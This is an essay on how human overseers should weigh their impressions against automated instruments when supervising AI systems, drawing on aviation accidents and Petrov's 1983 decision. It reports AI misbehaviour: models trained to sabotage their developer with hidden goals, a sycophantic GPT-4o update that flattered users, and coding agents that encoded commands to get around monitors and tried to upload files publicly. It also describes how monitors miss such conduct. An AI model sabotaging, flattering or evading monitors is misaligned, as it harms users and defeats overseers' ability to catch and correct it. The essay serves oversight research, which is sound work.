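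In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Of the 74 papers in the first review, only 10 included conditions in which participants found out the right answer after each case. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases and no practice.

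When Berger and colleagues reanalyzed the data, combinations tended to do slightly better than the stronger partner where participants received such feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly worse where they didn't (g = −0.17), though neither effect was clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper in studies where the AI explained its answers: combinations tended to do better with feedback (g = 0.3) and clearly did worse without it (g = −0.31). An explanation may help people only if they can learn which explanations to believe. No study in the set directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the studies could account for these results.

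Berger and colleagues also note that combining independent human and AI judgments with a statistical rule reliably beats either judgment alone. The losses appear when a person sees the AI's answer and combines it with their own judgment in their head. An overseer can therefore record the two verdicts separately and combine them using likelihood ratios measured on seeded cases. The test on those cases needs to record both verdicts every time, even when the case is harmless, because separate hit rates would not reveal an overlap like the one in Anthropic's study.

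### An audit that needed a person

Anthropic has also published a case in which a person clearly improved on an automated instrument. Before releasing a model, the company audits it for signs that it would act against its developers or users. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a shortened version of this audit could recognize a model that was sabotaging Anthropic's work.

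Researchers trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. To produce the training examples, they told a model to sabotage Anthropic's tasks and let it plan in private. They then removed the instruction and the planning, and trained the saboteurs on what remained. One learned from a model told to do as much damage as possible, and the other two from a model told to be subtle. None was trained to evade an audit, and even the subtle ones sometimes sabotaged openly. Two benign models served as a comparison.

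An automated auditing agent tested the five models in about 2,100 conversations, based on about 700 starting instructions. It scored each conversation for several kinds of worrying behavior and produced average scores and a written summary for every model. Sam Bowman, a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each benign model.

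On its own, the agent found only one of the three saboteurs, the one trained to do maximum damage. The other two had average scores no worse than those of the benign models, and their summaries did not describe them as saboteurs. Yet the agent had collected the evidence, including a conversation in which a model's private reasoning mentioned its hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. The agent's notes on individual conversations almost always identified the sabotage correctly, but the agent lost this information when it condensed thousands of conversations into one report.

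An average can hide such evidence. Suppose the typical conversation scores 3 out of 10 for worrying behavior, and 20 of 2,100 score 10 because they contain open sabotage. Those 20 raise the average by 20 × 7 / 2,100, or less than 0.1 points. But a single conversation in which a model explains its plan to sabotage the company has a very high likelihood ratio, because a benign model would almost never write it. In separate tests, an AI grader found no unmistakable sabotage by the benign models.

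Bowman sorted the conversations by the agent's scores and read the highest-scoring ones. A score for bizarre behavior was especially useful, although it did not measure sabotage directly. He could not have done this without the agent, because reading all 2,100 conversations in two hours would have left less than four seconds for each.

He also worked in much better conditions than the testers approving commands. He was an expert, he knew he was looking for saboteurs, and he had a few important decisions to make and time to follow up on anything strange. Three of the five models were saboteurs. Saboteurs would be far rarer in a real audit, so a larger share of the alarms would be false, like his suspicions about the benign models.

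The audit was small, with one auditor and five models. The agent failed partly because all five models misbehaved erratically more often than the Claude models Anthropic releases, which made the saboteurs harder to distinguish. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have succeeded alone if the benign models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5. Some of what Bowman added could also become part of the instrument. Even just having the agent always report its ten most alarming conversations alongside the averages would make it harder to misread.

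Treutlein and colleagues expect reading individual conversations to work much less well against a model that does only slightly poor work, since each instance would look like an honest mistake. An auditor might then have to compare average performance over many tasks, which would be hard to do by reading a few striking examples.

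## What to do when the impression and the instrument disagree

Likelihood ratios can settle a disagreement only if somebody has measured both sources on similar cases. Often nobody has, because the model is new or no test covered that kind of behavior. The overseer then has either an alarm that looks mistaken or an uneasy feeling despite a clean report, and may have only a few minutes to respond.

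Sometimes the instrument raises an alarm while the overseer feels calm. Suppose a monitor flags an agent's request to copy a table of customers, and the overseer, who has been reading the agent's messages all morning, sees nothing odd in it. That calm is weak evidence that the request is safe. A pilot in a long turn feels level even though the plane is banked, and Anthropic's paid testers approved 86 percent of clearly dangerous commands. The overseer should ask what fact would make the alarm false, such as the table containing only invented test data, and whether anyone can confirm it.

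Sometimes the overseer is uneasy but the instrument shows nothing. There may be no problem, or the instrument may not be running or may not measure what is bothering the overseer. The overseer needs to turn the vague feeling that "something is off about this agent" into a claim that a check could refute, such as "this agent agrees with users more often than last month's version did." The overseer can then test the claim and ask whether the instrument would have detected the change if it were real.

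An overseer whose impression disagrees with an instrument is like a pilot with the leans, who feels a strong tilt while a dial shows wings level. The pilot should check the dial against the other instruments, and should not roll the aircraft to make the feeling go away. Overseers who feel uneasy should likewise investigate, but should not rely on the feeling to decide what to do next.

### Should a worry count for more than reassurance?

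An overseer who is worried about the system may pause it and start a check, even if the instruments show no problem. If an instrument raises an alarm, an overseer may not cancel it just because the system seems fine to them, but a verified fact can justify cancelling it, like the broken leg in Meehl's example.

The main argument for this asymmetry is that a needless pause usually wastes some time, whereas a database leak can't be undone. The rule also lets a person catch bad actions the instrument misses, without letting them dismiss its alarms. Letting the testers dismiss alarms would have undone most of the classifier's catches in Anthropic's experiment.

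Another reason is that an AI system hiding something would gain a lot if it could talk its overseer out of an alarm. A fluent explanation is much less useful to it if only a confirmed fact can cancel the alarm.

The objection is that letting overseers veto freely brings back the bias and delay that instruments were supposed to reduce. A clumsy but harmless message may bother a reviewer more than a polished account of something harmful, and a reviewer who dislikes a project may keep finding reasons to pause it. When experts could override statistical predictions, they made exceptions too often, and overseers with a veto may do the same.

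The delay can be large. In the earlier example of 100,000 actions, a person who paused actions at the rate Claude Code users reject prompts would stop about 3,000 that the classifier had allowed, and only about one of those would be harmful. At five minutes each, checking them all would take about 250 hours of work.

Few organizations would accept that, and the rule works badly for individual commands that people review out of habit. It makes more sense for infrequent, major decisions, such as whether to release a model, approve a plan or let an agent keep running overnight. Worries about these decisions come up less often, and a day spent checking one is smaller relative to the stakes.

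This veto is narrower than the overrides that did harm in the older studies, so it leaves less room for bias. The experts in those studies replaced the formula's answer with their own, whereas here an overseer's worry only starts a check, and the decision depends on the result. A biased overseer will still send the wrong things to be checked, which wastes time and may be unfair to some colleagues, but cannot approve anything the instrument has flagged.

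An organization can limit the remaining damage by giving each pause an expiry time, asking the overseer to write down the worry, and counting how often the checks find something. If the checks found nothing in an overseer's last 40 pauses, a shorter check may be enough for the next one.

The other half of the rule also has a drawback. If 83 percent of alerts are false, as in the same example, most of the overseers' checks will confirm that nothing happened. That is tolerable if a typical check, such as looking up whether a table holds test data, takes a minute. If each one takes an hour, people will start approving checks as habitually as they approve commands, and the organization would do better to improve the instrument.

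### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

OpenAI had to decide whether to trust good instrument readings or uneasy experts when it updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published a week after the release, describes the decision in unusual detail.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

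Before a release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and separate safety evaluations. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and their ratings, preferences and usage are compared with those of other users. Experienced staff also talked with the model, in sessions the company called "vibe checks," to catch problems that the evaluations and A/B tests might miss.

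The evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers, however, said its behavior felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. The company chose the favorable numbers over the testers' unease and released the model.

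The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The most basic question about an instrument is what it measures, and asking it would have exposed the gap. The A/B test measured whether users liked the model. Sycophancy can make users like a model more, so a good result could not rule it out. The test was also less independent of people's impressions than it looked, since it combined the impressions of many users, some of whom may have enjoyed the flattery.

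Asking whether developers had trained the system on what the instrument measured would have given a second warning. OpenAI had just added thumbs-up ratings to the training reward, and the A/B test also counted thumbs-up ratings, so training could improve the test result without improving the model.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that 5 percent of updates have a serious behavioral fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 60 percent of the faulty updates and 15 percent of the sound ones. Their unease then has a likelihood ratio of 4. The other likelihood ratios in the table are also assumptions:

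| What the good result came from | Its likelihood ratio | Chance of a fault, given the testers' unease |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluation that detects most faults of this kind | 0.17 | 3.5 percent |
| An evaluation that doesn't measure this kind of fault | 1 | 17 percent |
| A user test in which the fault itself raises scores | 1.5 | 24 percent |

If releasing a faulty update is ten times as bad as delaying a sound one, overseers should delay when the probability of a fault exceeds about 9 percent. A relevant evaluation would have justified going ahead despite the unease, but an irrelevant one should not have changed that unease. The model's popularity should, if anything, have increased it.

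Willison (2025), in the blog post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe checks. OpenAI's post of the same title likewise calls the release the wrong decision and says the testers had picked up on a blind spot in its metrics. Both judgments are fair, but they were made with hindsight. OpenAI has not published how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If they feel that way about most updates, their unease about this one was weak evidence of a problem.

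The asymmetric rule would have required OpenAI to pause and find out what the testers had noticed, whether or not it believed them. For example, the company could have written 200 prompts in which a user proposes an obviously bad plan, and counted how often the old and new versions of the model endorsed it. A large difference would have identified the fault. If there was no difference, the company would have had reason to look at something else, such as tone.

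OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even on the basis of qualitative signals when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and improve its other evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision.
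- It would sometimes invite volunteers to test a model before release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The commitment to block releases on qualitative signals is close to the half of the asymmetric rule that lets a worry stop a release. The new evaluations may be more durable, because they will measure sycophancy in later models even when no tester feels uneasy.

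### Air India 855 and the instrument that stuck

On 1 January 1978, an Air India Boeing 747 took off from Bombay for Dubai after dark, with 213 people on board. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 747-237B VT-EBD, Sunday 1 January 1978*, the aircraft made a gentle right turn over the Arabian Sea and leveled its wings, but the captain's attitude indicator still showed a right bank. The crew could see no horizon to check it against.

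The captain said something had happened to his instrument. The copilot replied that his had also toppled and looked fine, an ambiguous answer that the captain may have taken to confirm that the aircraft was banking right. The captain rolled left to correct a bank that didn't exist. The flight engineer had noticed that the captain's indicator disagreed with the standby one, and as the aircraft passed 40 degrees of left bank he said, "Don't go by that one." The bank reached 108 degrees, and the aircraft hit the sea 3 kilometers offshore, killing everyone on board.

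The investigators attributed the crash to the captain's control inputs after his indicator malfunctioned, and to the crew's failure to regain control using the other instruments. They also criticized the copilot for not monitoring the instruments or helping the captain work out the aircraft's attitude. In later US litigation, Boeing's lawyer denied that equipment had failed and blamed the captain's condition. A judge rejected the negligence claims against the manufacturers.

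According to the investigators, the captain believed the dial in front of him, as a simple version of instrument discipline recommends. He lacked the cross-check, which compares an indication with another source that would not fail in the same way. A standby attitude indicator helps because it has a separate gyroscope. The compass helps more generally because it measures heading instead of attitude. In ordinary flight, an aircraft banked to the right turns right, so its heading increases. If the attitude indicator shows a right bank while the heading decreases, one of the two instruments is wrong, and a turn indicator or the standby attitude indicator can show which.

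Once pilots have identified the faulty instrument, they need to stop using it. This can be difficult because the dial is still in its usual place and still looks authoritative. In training, instructors often cover an instrument so that the student has to fly with the others. Similarly, an overseer who finds that a monitor has been reading incomplete logs should take its score off the dashboard until somebody repairs it, because a warning note beside a green light is easy to overlook.

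A second source doesn't help if nobody acts on it. In December 1999, a Korean Air Boeing 747 freighter crashed after taking off from London Stansted, killing all four crew members. Kaminski-Morrow, reporting on the British investigation for FlightGlobal, writes that the captain's indicator showed wings level while the aircraft was in a steep left bank. The crew of the previous flight had reported the fault, but the airline's ground engineer did not fix it. Albright adds in a case study that a comparator alarm sounded because the indicators disagreed, and that the flight engineer called out the problem. The captain responded to neither, and the first officer said nothing.

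In both accidents, somebody noticed the disagreement in time to speak up but had no agreed way to make the captain stop. The equivalent in AI oversight would be a junior colleague who sees two monitors give conflicting readings and can only mention it. The asymmetric rule would let that colleague pause the system.

### Air France 447 and the unreliable-airspeed drill

The captain of Air India 855 trusted a failed instrument. The crew of Air France 447 did not respond properly to an instrument failure that lasted about a minute, or to a warning that was correct. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation authority (BEA), reconstructs the flight from its recorders.

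An Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls. Airliners measure their speed with pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Just after 2:10 a.m., ice crystals probably blocked the probes. The speed on the left display dropped from about 275 knots to 60, and the autopilot disconnected.

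The pilot flying pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other copilot correctly said that they had lost the speeds, but neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and slowed until it stalled, meaning the wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

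The airspeed readings were wrong for 29 seconds on the left display and for at most 61 seconds on the right, so the original fault was gone for most of the descent. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The BEA found that each time the warning sounded, the aircraft had exceeded the angle of attack that should trigger it.

The investigators think the copilots may have failed to register the warning under stress or may have considered it false. The pilot flying may also have thought the aircraft was going too fast, since he said he had the impression that they "have speed." If so, he believed the opposite of what the correct instrument indicated.

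His doubts about the warning would have been fairly ordinary. The investigators examined 17 similar events and found that crews had rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure and that many had thought the stall warning didn't fit their situation. Those crews survived, so disbelieving the warning had done them little harm. After a run of harmless alerts, an overseer can likewise learn that disbelieving them does little harm.

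The warning also had a dangerous flaw. It stopped when the stall was at its worst, because the computers treated the angle measurements as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. A person who judged each action by whether the alarm stopped would have learned to do the wrong thing.

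AI monitors could have the same flaw. If an agent stops writing logs, a monitor that reads them may have nothing to flag, so its alerts would stop just when the overseer has the least information. When an alarm stops, the overseer should confirm that the instrument is still receiving data before concluding that the danger has passed.

Airbus's safety magazine, *Safety First* (2007), described the drill for unreliable airspeed about 18 months before the accident. If the problem endangers the flight, the pilots first set a memorized pitch angle and engine thrust. They then level off if necessary and look for the faulty airspeed source. If they find it, they fly with the remaining sources; otherwise, they fly without any speed reading, using printed tables of pitch and thrust.

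The drill works because, for a given weight and configuration, a known pitch and thrust produce a roughly known speed. Pitch comes from inertial sensors, which ice in a pitot probe doesn't affect. For the closely related A340, SmartCockpit's *A340 Unreliable Speed Indication* gives climb thrust and 5 degrees of pitch above about 10,000 feet. The pilots also turn off the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the flight director, which shows recommended control inputs. On Air France 447 the flight director stayed on, and at times it showed nose-up inputs. The investigators think this may have made the pilot's inputs seem right to him.

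The order of the drill is the most useful part for overseers. The pilots make the aircraft safe before they know what has failed, so a wrong diagnosis does less damage. But the drill begins with a judgment about whether the flight is in danger, and a crew under stress can get that wrong. The procedure's name also caused trouble, because some of the crews in the 17 events were sure their airspeed reading was wrong and so saw no use for a procedure about doubtful airspeed.

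Airbus also warns pilots not to reject a reading just because it differs from the others. Two or even all three speed sources can show the same wrong value if ice has affected their probes in the same way. If two are wrong, a majority vote would remove the only correct reading.

The same caution applies to AI monitors. Suppose each of three monitors misses 17 percent of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the same action about 0.5 percent of the time (0.17³). If they are copies of one model reading the same log, the figure could be close to 17 percent. When two monitors pass an action and the third flags it, an overseer should find out what the third one read before dismissing the flag.

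### Petrov's decision in 1983

Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of a person who was right to disbelieve an instrument. On 26 September 1983 he was commanding a bunker near Moscow that validated satellite warnings of an American missile attack. The satellite system reported one launch, then four more. Petrov judged the warning to be false.

He gave three reasons. The main one was that if the United States started a nuclear war, it would launch a massive attack, because five missiles could not cripple the Soviet Union. He also distrusted the satellite system, which had entered service only that year, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). Finally, as Physics Today recounts, ground-based radar showed nothing unusual.

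Petrov's reasons differed in strength. Radar could detect missiles only after they rose above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes later than the satellites could. In the first minutes, the radar screens would have been empty whether or not an attack was under way, so they were not yet evidence. The small number of missiles was evidence of a false alarm from the start, if Petrov was right about American strategy. He also told a newspaper that he had a funny feeling in his gut, which was a weaker reason than the number of missiles.

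Forden and colleagues think sunlight probably caused the false alarm. That night the satellite, an American missile field and the sun were almost in line, and high clouds may have reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors. The Soviet Union apparently responded by having another satellite watch the same fields from a very different angle, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections. This hardware cross-check is a better safeguard than relying on another officer to recognize a false alarm, as Petrov did.

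Petrov's success doesn't show that people should generally overrule alarms. No American attack ever came, so an officer who dismissed every warning without thinking would also have been right every time. We therefore can't tell from this case whether Petrov would have recognized a real attack. It is also only one correct dismissal, and the usual 95 percent confidence interval for a success rate based on one success in one attempt runs from about 3 to 100 percent. Finally, people remember Petrov because he was right, which makes his story a biased sample of human judgment.

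The case exposes a gap in the asymmetric rule, which assumes that obeying an alarm is the cautious choice. If Petrov had reported the alarm as genuine, he could have set off an irreversible nuclear launch. An AI monitor could create a smaller version of this problem if its alarm automatically deleted an agent's files or cut off a hospital's scheduling system. The rule should therefore let either a worry or an alarm move the system to a safe state, but require independent confirmation for anything irreversible.

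Petrov believed that investigators afterwards tried to make him a scapegoat to avoid admitting that the system had flaws. An overseer who expects similar treatment will hesitate to pause anything, even when the written rule allows it.

### A procedure for disagreements

The same four steps work for an alarm that looks wrong and for a worry that no instrument supports. They are meant for cases where a person has time to act. Decisions that must be made faster need rules fixed in advance.

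1. **Hold a safe state.** Stop the agent from taking new actions that would be hard to reverse, and keep its records. The safe state isn't always "off." An agent halfway through moving a database may need to finish the current step or restore the old copy first.
2. **Consult a source that fails differently.** Look at the database itself instead of the agent's description of it, or use a monitor built on another model with access to other records. For a worry, first ask whether the silent instrument measures the suspected fault and is running.
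3. **Record both readings.** Write down what the instrument showed, what the overseer thought and why, before anyone knows the answer. Add the result of the check later. These records will eventually provide the hit rates and false-alarm rates that were missing this time.
4. **Decide.** Cancel an alarm only if a confirmed fact explains it. Drop a worry if a check that could have confirmed it finds nothing. If the check settles neither, keep the restrictions on irreversible actions and pass the case to someone with the authority and time to investigate.

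## Deciding in advance which source is obeyed

Working through a disagreement between sources step by step takes minutes, but some conflicts leave people only seconds to act. A precedence rule sets in advance which source people obey. Aviation adopted a clear precedence rule for avoiding mid-air collisions only after two crews in the same emergency had obeyed different sources.

### The collision at Überlingen

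On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed near Überlingen in southern Germany. Each had a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by radio without relying on controllers on the ground. When TCAS predicts a near-collision, it issues a resolution advisory, an order to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate, so if one crew is told to climb, the other is told to descend.

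*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before the collision. One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic from two workstations while his colleague rested. He did not know that maintenance work had disabled the visual alert that would have warned him of the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision, and he noticed it late.

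| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 43 | The controller orders a descent | No order from the controller |
| 35 | TCAS orders a climb, but the crew keeps descending | TCAS orders a descent, and the captain descends |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend | Descending |
| 13 | Descending | The crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear it |
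| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb | Descending |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no assigned duties on that flight, pointed out twice that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The first time, the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

The crew had no time for a discussion. At the standard rate of 1,500 feet per minute, an aircraft climbs or descends 250 feet in ten seconds, so ten seconds of debate means 250 feet less separation. The BFU also concluded that neither crew could have avoided the collision by sight, because it was dark and the aircraft were closing at more than 700 knots.

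Either source would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had obeyed it. The BFU thinks the controller's order, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also told the Boeing to descend. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a review of the accident's lessons, concludes that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. A precedence rule therefore has to make everyone follow the same source, as well as pick a good one.

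AI systems can produce the same kind of clash. Suppose a company has a security monitor that pauses suspicious agents and a separate program that restarts any agent that stops responding. Each is sensible alone, but a paused agent stops responding, so the second program restarts it. Somebody has to decide in advance that the pause takes precedence over the restart.

### The rule after Überlingen, and how well pilots follow it

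Pilots already had rules about TCAS in 2002, but they conflicted. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, 2002) noted in a letter to governments that it had told pilots in its 1997 training objectives to follow the advisory if a controller contradicted it. But ICAO's operating procedures left the choice to the pilot's judgment. The Tupolev's manual prohibited maneuvers against an advisory in one paragraph and described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions in another. According to the FAA, the two airlines had trained their crews in opposite priorities.

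There had also been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Air Lines aircraft nearly collided after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. The sudden maneuver that separated them seriously injured nine people. The Japanese investigation report is dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services — Aircraft Operations*, as amended in 2003, requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, and never to maneuver in the opposite direction. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) gives as the main reason that a controller who doesn't know about the advisory may contradict it. FlightGlobal adds that the controller's radar updates more slowly than TCAS, and that a pilot who sees another aircraft may be looking at the wrong one.

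The rule has exceptions. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby ground take priority over TCAS, and pilots may disregard an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft. These resemble Meehl's broken leg, but ICAO identified them in advance, so pilots don't have to invent them under pressure. ICAO also kept a general clause that preserves the pilot's best judgment and full authority. In its 2004 report, the BFU criticized the clause as it stood at the time of the accident, along with similar wording in German law, arguing that the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give." That seems right when the pilot has only glimpsed lights in the dark, but a stall warning gives the pilot a better basis.

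Even a clear rule doesn't guarantee obedience. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* describes a study by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, of radar data from nine million flight hours. Pilots followed only 38 percent of advisories, and in 58 percent of cases they did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international federation of controllers (IFATCA), gives a figure of 34 percent for opposite maneuvers alone. When the researchers looked 12 seconds after the advisory, pilots did better but still flew almost a third incorrectly. According to FlightGlobal, EUROCONTROL acknowledges that the study is poorly suited to determining directly whether these responses made flying less safe.

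Pilots themselves report better compliance. In a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, summarized in EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, they reported not following 15 percent of advisories. The two figures measure different things, since a pilot who responds too slowly may still count that as following. The most common reason, at 45 percent, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft. ICAO's procedures warn that what a pilot sees may be misleading, especially at night. The Tupolev crew had also seen the Boeing, and the navigator said it would pass beneath them.

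### When the machine acts first

If people often fail to follow an urgent order, engineers can let a machine carry it out. Airbus has a function that helps crews fly TCAS advisories through the autopilot or flight director. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) goes further and takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory developed the system with the manufacturer Lockheed Martin. It uses satellite navigation and a digital map of the terrain to compare the aircraft's projected path with the ground ahead. If a crash is imminent, it begins a recovery at the last instant. The pilot can override it.

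Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 saves, involving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* reports that it also saved three F-22s, including one whose pilot was disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes another case, in which a trainee lost consciousness from high acceleration in an F-16 and the system pulled the aircraft away from the ground. A precedence rule that the pilot has to follow could not have saved a pilot who was unconscious.

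These results are impressive, though they come mostly from organizations that built or use the system. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* also states that flying into terrain accounts for 75 percent of F-16 fatalities and that the system can prevent 98 percent of these. The second figure describes what the system should be able to do. A full assessment would also need counts of unnecessary activations and of crashes the system failed to prevent.

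The design limits the harm from a false alarm, because the aircraft climbs unnecessarily and the pilot can usually resume the flight. Air Combat Command lists a requirement that the system activate only when it must do so to prevent a ground collision. Because the system waits until the last instant, a pilot who knew about the danger would normally have pulled up already, so the pilot's inaction is further evidence that the pilot is unaware or incapacitated. However, waiting so long may leave no time for a second attempt.

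### Why people can't review every AI action

An AI overseer can also run out of time because there are too many actions to review. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each takes one action every 10 seconds:

1,000 agents × 360 actions an hour = 360,000 actions an hour

If a person needs 30 seconds to judge an action, one reviewer can handle 120 an hour. Reviewing everything would take 3,000 people, or three for every agent. A monitor reduces the work to the actions it flags. The table uses the false-alarm rates of the two stages of the Claude Code classifier, and assumes 40-hour weeks for continuous cover:

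| What people review | Actions an hour | People on duty | Staff for continuous cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 360,000 | 3,000 | 12,600 |
| The 8.5 percent flagged by the quick first stage | 30,600 | 255 | about 1,070 |
| The 0.4 percent still flagged after the second stage | 1,440 | 12 | about 50 |

Twelve people would be enough only if the flags arrived at even intervals. In practice they would sometimes arrive in bursts, and a team with no slack would keep falling further behind. With 15 people on duty, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 3 seconds.

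The monitor also has to stop the flagged action while somebody reviews it. Otherwise the agent will take three more actions during a 30-second review, and the reviewer may approve something that has already happened. In this example, holding flagged actions would slow each agent only a little, stopping it about 1.4 times an hour for half a minute, or 1.2 percent of its time.

The savings depend on letting the other 99.6 percent of actions, which the monitor doesn't flag, go ahead without review. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, the agents take 36 harmful actions an hour. At the 17 percent miss rate Anthropic measured for real overeager actions, about six of these would go ahead without anyone seeing them. The monitor would flag the other 30, adding slightly to the reviewers' work. Hiring more careful reviewers wouldn't reduce the number missed. That would require a better monitor, a second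 monitor that misses different actions, or agents with fewer permissions.

Reviewing everything might not catch those six either, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands. It would also be expensive, because it would take three thousand people, each reviewing 120 prompts an hour.

### Checking after the session or before the action

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents shows what a company can learn from a monitor without putting it in control. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports the company's first five months of results. A monitor based on GPT-5.4 Thinking examined tens of millions of agent trajectories, which are records of the agents' actions and reasoning. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level.

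That is about seven moderate alerts a day, which a small team can investigate properly. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9 percent of internal coding traffic and that more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. The behaviors it found included agents encoding commands to get around monitors and trying to upload files to the public internet.

According to Tarre, the monitor flagged everything employees had reported, as well as cases they had not. This suggests that employees' impressions added little to what it caught. But employees reported only what they noticed, and they may have missed the same subtle behavior the monitor missed. Seeded attacks designed to escape notice would be a more demanding test.

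The monitor and the agents may also come from the same family of models. In an international agenda for AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, so human operators may struggle to verify the oversight. OpenAI has said it runs several different monitors on each trajectory, including older models, which should help if the monitors have different blind spots.

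The comparison with Claude Code shows how much the timing matters:

| | OpenAI's internal monitor, March 2026 | Claude Code's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| When does it check? | After the session | Before the action |
| What does it read? | The actions and the reasoning | The user's messages and the proposed commands |
| What happens after a flag? | Suspicious cases go to a person | The classifier blocks the action, and Claude usually tries another way |
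| When does a person step in? | Within 30 minutes for more serious cases | After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session |

An agent that acts every 10 seconds takes 180 actions in half an hour, on top of those it took before its session ended. OpenAI's arrangement therefore can't prevent the deletion of a database, which takes seconds. Preventing that requires something that can block the command, and OpenAI presented checks before an action as a later aim. The arrangement can still reveal a pattern that builds up over days. By OpenAI's reconstruction, its reasoning monitor would have given more than a day's warning of the Hugging Face break-in, so a half-hour delay would have mattered little there.

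### Handing control back after repeated blocks

Claude Code's rule shifts the final decision from a classifier to the user partway through a session. At first, the classifier can block an action without the user's input. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, and the user decides on each action.

It makes sense to involve a person at this point. If false alarms were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4 percent, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million sets of three actions (0.004³), so three blocks in a row are very unlikely to be separate accidents. Either the classifier keeps getting something about the task wrong, such as whether a server belongs to the company, or the agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't. The user may be able to tell which.

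Twenty blocks spread over a session are weaker evidence of misbehavior. At the same false-alarm rate of 0.4%, 5,000 harmless actions would produce 20 false alarms on average. An agent sending one action to the classifier every 10 seconds would reach 5,000 actions in about 14 hours, so a long overnight run could trigger the rule without any misbehavior.

The person who takes over may make poor decisions. They may have been away for hours, and they now have to judge individual commands, which Anthropic's testers did badly. The crew of Air France 447 faced a similarly sudden handover when the autopilot disconnected, and they lost control of a flyable aircraft within minutes. The person also gains the power to approve actions just when alarms are most frequent.

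The handover does give the user a clear warning, which the testers never had. In the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, programmers fixed more hidden defects right after a visible failure, although that finding was only suggestive. A user who has just seen three blocks may be more alert than usual for the first few prompts. The testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, so this alertness may not last.

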